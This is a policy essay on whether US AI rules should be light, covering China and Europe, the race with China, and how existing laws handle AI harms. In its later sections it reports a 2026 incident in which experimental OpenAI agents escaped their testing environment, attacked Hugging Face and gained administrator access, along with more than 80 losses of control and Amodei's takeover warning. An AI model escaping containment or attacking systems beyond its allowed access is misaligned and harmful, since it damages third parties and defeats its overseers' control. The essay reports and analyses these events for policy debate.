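Hedger's two aims, staying ahead of China and spreading American technology, can therefore conflict. A chip in a Malaysian data center extends the reach of the American stack, but Chinese companies can also use it to train a model. Exporting to trusted customers, with checks on who uses the chips, would serve both aims, and Hedger's argument doesn't rule this out. But those checks are ex ante regulation, and in this case they may be protecting the US lead over China.

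Success in the race that Sacks describes also depends on price and openness. China Daily reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model over 30 days in September and October 2026 on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. A Z.ai model ranked third. The rankings exclude customers who buy directly from a laboratory, so they probably overstate China's share of the world market. They still suggest that China can win users without having the best model.

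### China's own rules

Chinese developers also face rules before release. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Generated content must reflect "core socialist values". These rules exempt research and services not open to the Chinese public. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated material visibly and in the file's metadata.

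On paper, China controls what chatbots may say far more tightly than any American state does. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that China is much more lenient in practice. Zhang says the rules offer the public little protection and mainly signal to companies, investors and local officials that Beijing supports the industry. Consistent with this, the first draft of the 2023 rules required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final version calls for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

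Zhang's argument partly supports Hedger's. If China enforces its rules leniently, a strict American regime would put American companies at a disadvantage that would not show up in a comparison of statutes. But Zhang also warns that leniency could let problems grow into serious accidents. Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American companies while registering their products in advance, so a modest advance requirement is evidently compatible with fast progress. It is unknown how much the requirement would have burdened them under strict enforcement.

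### Europe

Hedger calls the EU's AI Act "stifling" and "paranoid", and quotes NetChoice's claim that Europe lacks "a serious tech sector of any kind". The AI Act can't explain that weakness, because it became law only in 2024 and Europe had fallen behind long before then. Hedger could answer that the act continues a long European habit of regulating early. Venture deals fell after Europe's privacy law took effect, which gives that answer some support.

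But Europe has handicaps besides regulation. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, reported in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), written for the European Commission, that the EU raised only 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for the United States. He also reported that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which is a heavy burden for anyone training large models. National differences also make it hard for a startup to grow across the EU, which supports Hedger's complaint about a patchwork better than his preference for light rules. Draghi blamed excessive regulation too, but as one cause among several.

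Japan, like Europe, has not produced a leading frontier model, even though its 2025 AI law relies on cooperation and contains no penalties. The EU's AI Act also binds American developers that sell in Europe, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. If such duties were crippling, American companies should have suffered as well.

The EU has conceded part of the case against its AI Act. In July 2026 it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The technical standards companies needed in order to comply were running late. This supports Hedger's warning about writing detailed rules before anyone knows how to meet them. The postponement covers systems used in areas such as hiring and lending, so it has little bearing on safety duties for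 frontier models.

### Racing and restraint

AI safety advocates answer that some safety rules protect the US lead. If China stole the weights of an American frontier model, it would gain months of progress without paying for the training, so requiring companies to secure their weights directly helps the US compete. Rules could also help prevent expensive accidents. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that within 6 to 12 months a group of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei runs Anthropic, and his warning is a judgment rather than a measurement. If it is even roughly right, a few weeks of testing would cost little compared with the damage.

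The deeper disagreement is about what the winner of the race would gain. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces Biden's export controls partly to a belief that the first country to build human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance. If so, losing by a month could be as bad as losing by five years. If the leader gains only a temporary advantage, a slightly smaller lead means losing some sales and some military edge, which leaves more room for caution.

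The race could also end badly for both countries. If hurrying makes both more likely to lose control of their systems, each may prefer mutual restraint even to winning. An agreement could then hold, as long as each could check that the other was complying. But if each government would rather race whatever the other does, restraint by one only gives the other an advantage, which is the standard reply to safety advocates.

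The argument against unilateral restraint is still strong, because American rules don't bind Chinese developers. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model. Slowing American companies would not address either problem.

Many safety advocates accept this. Lifland thinks that making advanced AI safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires a deal with China. Lifland would pause American development while seeking a deal and, if China refused and was determined to race, resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei wants milder measures, with outside evaluators inside each company and coordination among democratic countries, and believes these could gain a year or two without giving up the lead. On the estimates above, the lead is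 less than a year, so the plan depends on slowing China down, for example with chip controls, or on reaching an agreement with it.

An international agreement to pace AI development is a long way off. The Center for American Progress describes an open letter, signed by people who build frontier models, that urges the US government to back international efforts to pace automated AI development but does not specify how the pacing would work. Hedger's objection that regulation harms US competitiveness applies fully to a long American pause without such an agreement, but hardly at all to publishing a safety framework or guarding a model's weights.

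## Whether existing laws cover AI harms: statutes, lawsuits and incidents

Waiting for a harm before regulating is sensible if existing law can deal with that harm once it happens. In his March 2025 comment to the White House, Hedger argued that current legal structures "can effectively address high-risk AI failures". He called the view of AI as an unregulated "wild west" a "fictional framework designed to justify greater government control over technology".

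Hedger is right that AI is not a wild west. A lender that discriminates breaks the law whether it uses a clerk or an AI model. The claim about high-risk failures is much harder to defend, because a law can apply to an event and still do little to prevent it or repair the damage.

### The laws on Hedger's list

Hedger matches most of the familiar worries about AI to a law:

| Harm | Laws Hedger names | What they do |
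|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in jobs, housing and lending | Civil Rights Act, Fair Housing Act, Americans with Disabilities Act | Ban biased decisions, whatever technology produces them |
| Unfair credit decisions | Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) | Let people dispute errors in their credit files; make lenders explain refusals |
| Deception of consumers | FTC Act | Bans unfair and deceptive business practices |
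| Leaked medical records, unsafe medical AI | Health privacy law (HIPAA), FDA rules | Protect patient data; require FDA review of many devices before sale |
| Misuse of student records | Student privacy law (FERPA) | Limits what schools may disclose |
| Deepfakes that damage a reputation | Defamation and false light | Let the victim sue |
| Deepfakes that keep people from voting | Federal election law | Allows prosecution |

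He adds that state consumer protection and civil rights laws also apply to AI. The list is mostly accurate, but it relies less on acting after harm occurs than his general argument does, since the FDA reviews many devices before anyone has been hurt. It contains nothing about AI agents that break into computers, help with weapons or escape their developers' control.

That omission follows from the sectoral approach. Hedger argues that a banking regulator already understands lending, so teaching it about AI is easier than teaching a new AI agency about lending, medicine and everything else. This works well for a product with one use, but a frontier model has thousands, and no sectoral agency supervises the laboratory where a company trains and tests it. Hedger concedes that "certain AI applications" may need targeted updates, but a laboratory accident can happen before a model has any application.

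The approach also depends on agencies explaining how old laws apply to new tools. In his October 2025 comment, Hedger listed many products of Biden's executive order that "warrant review and potentially formal rescission and replacement", including guidance on AI in tenant screening and on discrimination when federal contractors use AI to hire. He complained that the Labor Department's AI principles mostly repeated existing law. But a landlord who wants to obey the Fair Housing Act may need guidance that restates the law, and withdrawing it would add to the uncertainty that Hedger says harms investment.

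### Where enforcement already works

Fraud cases offer the clearest support for Hedger's position. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" but had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC didn't need an AI statute to charge the company with deception in 2024, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and stop making claims it couldn't support.

Discrimination law also works when someone notices the discrimination. iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, used software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant discovered this by reapplying with a later birth date and getting an interview. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued, and the company settled for $365,000 in 2023. An age cutoff is easy to expose this way, but discrimination by a model that weighs hundreds of details about each applicant would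 be much harder to detect. This is the usual argument for requiring companies to test such systems and keep records.

A law also does little if officials stop enforcing it. In April 2025, a month after Hedger's first comment, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which challenge practices that disadvantage a group and don't require proof of intent. Biased software usually produces this kind of discrimination. Private plaintiffs and states can still sue, so state law matters more to Hedger's argument now than it did when he wrote the list.

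The remedies Hedger listed left a gap for deepfakes. Defamation suits are slow, some states don't recognize false light claims, and neither remedy quickly removes an image from the internet. Hedger also recommended detection tools, citing a 99% success rate reported by a company that sells one. In April 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The act is the kind of narrow, national update Hedger says he wants, though it came after years of abuse.

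### Chatbots and injured teenagers

Courts have not settled how far existing law protects people harmed by conversations with a chatbot. In the best-known cases, families sued Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it.

In one case, a Florida mother argued that Character.AI's app was a defectively designed product. The company replied that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 the federal judge let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that its output was speech. Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the cases, so no appeals court resolved the question.

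Other governments are now bringing similar claims. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that at least eight states have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued the company over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. A statute could establish in advance whether an AI company has a duty to warn the police about a user, instead of leaving courts to decide years later.

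Winning a case doesn't guarantee payment. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with debts of more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval. If the debts are close to $50 million, the sale would cover about 64% of them before bankruptcy costs. Injured people usually rank behind lenders who hold collateral, and the filing pauses most lawsuits against the company. Families who settled earlier may be better off, particularly if Google contributed, but the terms are confidential.

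The bankruptcy also counts against the idea that ex post rules are easy on startups. Character.AI mainly blamed the cost of developing its product, but a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) also cites "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". A young company can budget for a known duty more easily than for a lawsuit of unknown size. Hedger could reply that a company whose product injures children should face that risk, and that the many startups that injure nobody pay nothing.

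### When the damage exceeds what a company can pay

Liability prevents harm by making companies expect to pay for the damage their carelessness causes. The incentive weakens when the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth, because its owners can't lose more than they have invested.

Suppose a developer has $2 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the company can pay at most $2 billion, so its expected payout is only $2 million a year. If victims have an even chance of proving that its model caused the damage, the expected payout falls to $1 million. A precaution that costs $10 million a year and halves the risk would spare the public $50 million a year in expected damage, but an owner who considered only liability would not buy it because it would save the company only $500,000 a year.

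Courts can raise damages to make up for cases that victims fail to prove, but they can't collect more than a company has. This limit matters much less for a developer worth a trillion dollars, so the argument applies most strongly to smaller laboratories. That is uncomfortable for safety advocates, because laws such as California's SB 53 use size thresholds that exempt small firms from the heavier duties.

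Proof remains difficult whatever the size of the company. Someone who builds a biological weapon might have used several models, a textbook and a colleague's advice. A model's developer would argue that the crime was the attacker's own act and that the information was available elsewhere. If the model was open-weight, there may be no record of the conversation. Even if every victim's family wins in court, compensation is a poor substitute for preventing the deaths.

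### California against OpenAI

An incident in July 2026 tested whether existing laws cover a loss of control over AI. Hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

On November 16, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws. The public nuisance law, which dates from 1872, lets officials act against conduct that endangers the community at large. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public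 about its precautions.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. As of early December 2026, the court had not ruled. The nuisance claim could fail because courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends to companies' products. A California appeals court upheld a nuisance claim against lead paint makers in 2017, while Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid maker in 2021.

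Hedger can reasonably count the suit in his favor, because the state found existing laws that plausibly cover runaway AI agents and didn't wait for legislators to write new ones. Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) quotes Bonta making nearly the same point as Hedger, that new technology doesn't put the people behind it "above the law".

But the remedies are modest compared with the risk Bonta describes. The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the fines would total $200,000, though they could be far larger if the court counted each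 misled customer instead. The court order matters more than the fines, but it would come after the attack.

The incident also fits poorly with NetChoice's view of what is left to regulate. When it supported the ten-year moratorium, NetChoice spoke of restricting "real, demonstrable harms by criminals abusing these important tools", but no criminal directed the agents at Hugging Face. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who knowingly or intentionally break into computers, so it is hard to apply when nobody told the agents to break in.

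### Acting before the harm

AI safety advocates want frontier developers to test for dangerous abilities, disclose the results and their precautions, and report serious incidents. The complaint gives them good evidence for incident reporting. It lists attacks on other organizations and a case in which agents gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents, and that the full number of incidents is still unknown. If OpenAI had had a clear duty to report each loss of control promptly, officials, other laboratories and possible victims could have received warnings much earlier.

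The incident gives less support to the case for testing before release, because the agents escaped during testing. A rule aimed at this danger would have to cover how laboratories contain and monitor unreleased models. SB 53 was already in force in July and did not prevent the attack, so publishing a safety framework is not enough on its own.

The FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, goes further. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says it would require independent audits, incident reporting and ongoing risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size. An auditor might have noticed the warning signs that Bonta says OpenAI ignored or missed in the weeks before the attack.

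Dario Amodei of Anthropic connected these duties to preemption in June 2025, while the Senate was considering the moratorium. He argued in *The New York Times* that a ten-year ban was too blunt for a technology moving so fast. Without a federal plan, he wrote, states would be unable to act and there would be no national policy. He proposed a federal rule requiring frontier developers to publish how they test for severe risks and what they do about them, and he was willing to let it override state laws. Like Hedger, he wants a single national standard, but they differ over whether Congress should write it before blocking state laws. Amodei has the better argument on severe risks, because several years without a standard is a long time at the pace AI is advancing.

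In October 2025, Hedger listed federal AI guidance for review, including guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI abilities, and the Energy Department's tools for testing models. He doesn't object to any of these in particular, and his request allows for replacement. His general worry is that states turn voluntary federal guidance into law. But courts also need such guidance, because a judge deciding whether a developer was negligent has to know what a careful developer would have done, and a recognized method of testing helps show that. Rescinding the guidance without a replacement would weaken the lawsuits Hedger relies on.

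Defenders of waiting have two good replies. The first is that courts adapt. In 1916, eight years after the Model T appeared, New York's highest court held that Buick could be liable to a driver injured when a wheel collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. That decision did much to create modern product liability, without a legislature having to foresee the problem. The second is that early rules are often based on bad forecasts. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after such models became central to the industry.

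Both replies are stronger for familiar harms than for severe ones. Courts had time to adapt to cars, and a carmaker could afford to pay for most crashes. The poor forecasts were mostly about which products to regulate, and a duty to report incidents doesn't require a forecast. The danger at Hugging Face was also foreseeable because, according to the complaint, OpenAI itself had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

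### State law and the First Amendment

Hedger and NetChoice both rely on state consumer and civil rights law while supporting limits on state AI law. In testimony against a Connecticut AI bill, NetChoice (2026) argued that the state's unfair trade practices and data privacy acts already address AI risks.

These positions are compatible as long as preemption leaves general laws in force. The moratorium the House passed did this by exempting criminal laws and laws that treat AI like any other technology. A state could still have sued an AI company for fraud or discrimination, but could not have enforced a special duty to audit hiring software. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* likewise says that existing laws would continue to apply during a temporary pause.

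Later proposals protected existing laws less securely. A final Senate compromise included consumer protection and child safety laws among its exemptions, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Companies would have fought over that phrase in court. Hedger praised the light-touch approach of the White House's March 2026 framework, which asks Congress to preempt state laws on AI developer liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Depending on the wording, that could block suits like Bonta's and the families', which rely on the existing law that Hedger says is sufficient.

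A pause would also stop states from making the targeted updates that Hedger accepts in principle. A coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) compares broad preemption to Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. The comparison fits a pause that removes developer liability quite well, but is unfair to one that leaves general liability in place.

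NetChoice's free-speech litigation creates another conflict. In November 2026, NetChoice sued New York over a law that makes websites display state-written warnings. In *NetChoice Sues New York*, Foster (2026) says the case is about forcing services to act as the state's "mouthpieces". The law is not about AI, but the argument extends easily to warnings and disclosures on AI products. In a presentation to Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) used three NetChoice cases to argue that the First Amendment protects AI outputs and limits required labels and risk assessments, then advised them to rely on existing laws.

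If courts accept the broad version of this argument, those existing laws will cover less. Fraud and defamation suits would mostly survive, because the First Amendment gives little protection to lies that cheat or defame people. Suits over a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide would be much more likely to fail, since Character.AI has already raised this defense. Laws requiring safety disclosures would also be vulnerable. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with NetChoice against a California rule that made companies report on how their services might harm children. Breaking into another company's servers is conduct rather than speech, so the First Amendment would probably give OpenAI little protection for the attack itself, but it could still limit what a state may require a laboratory to publish beforehand.
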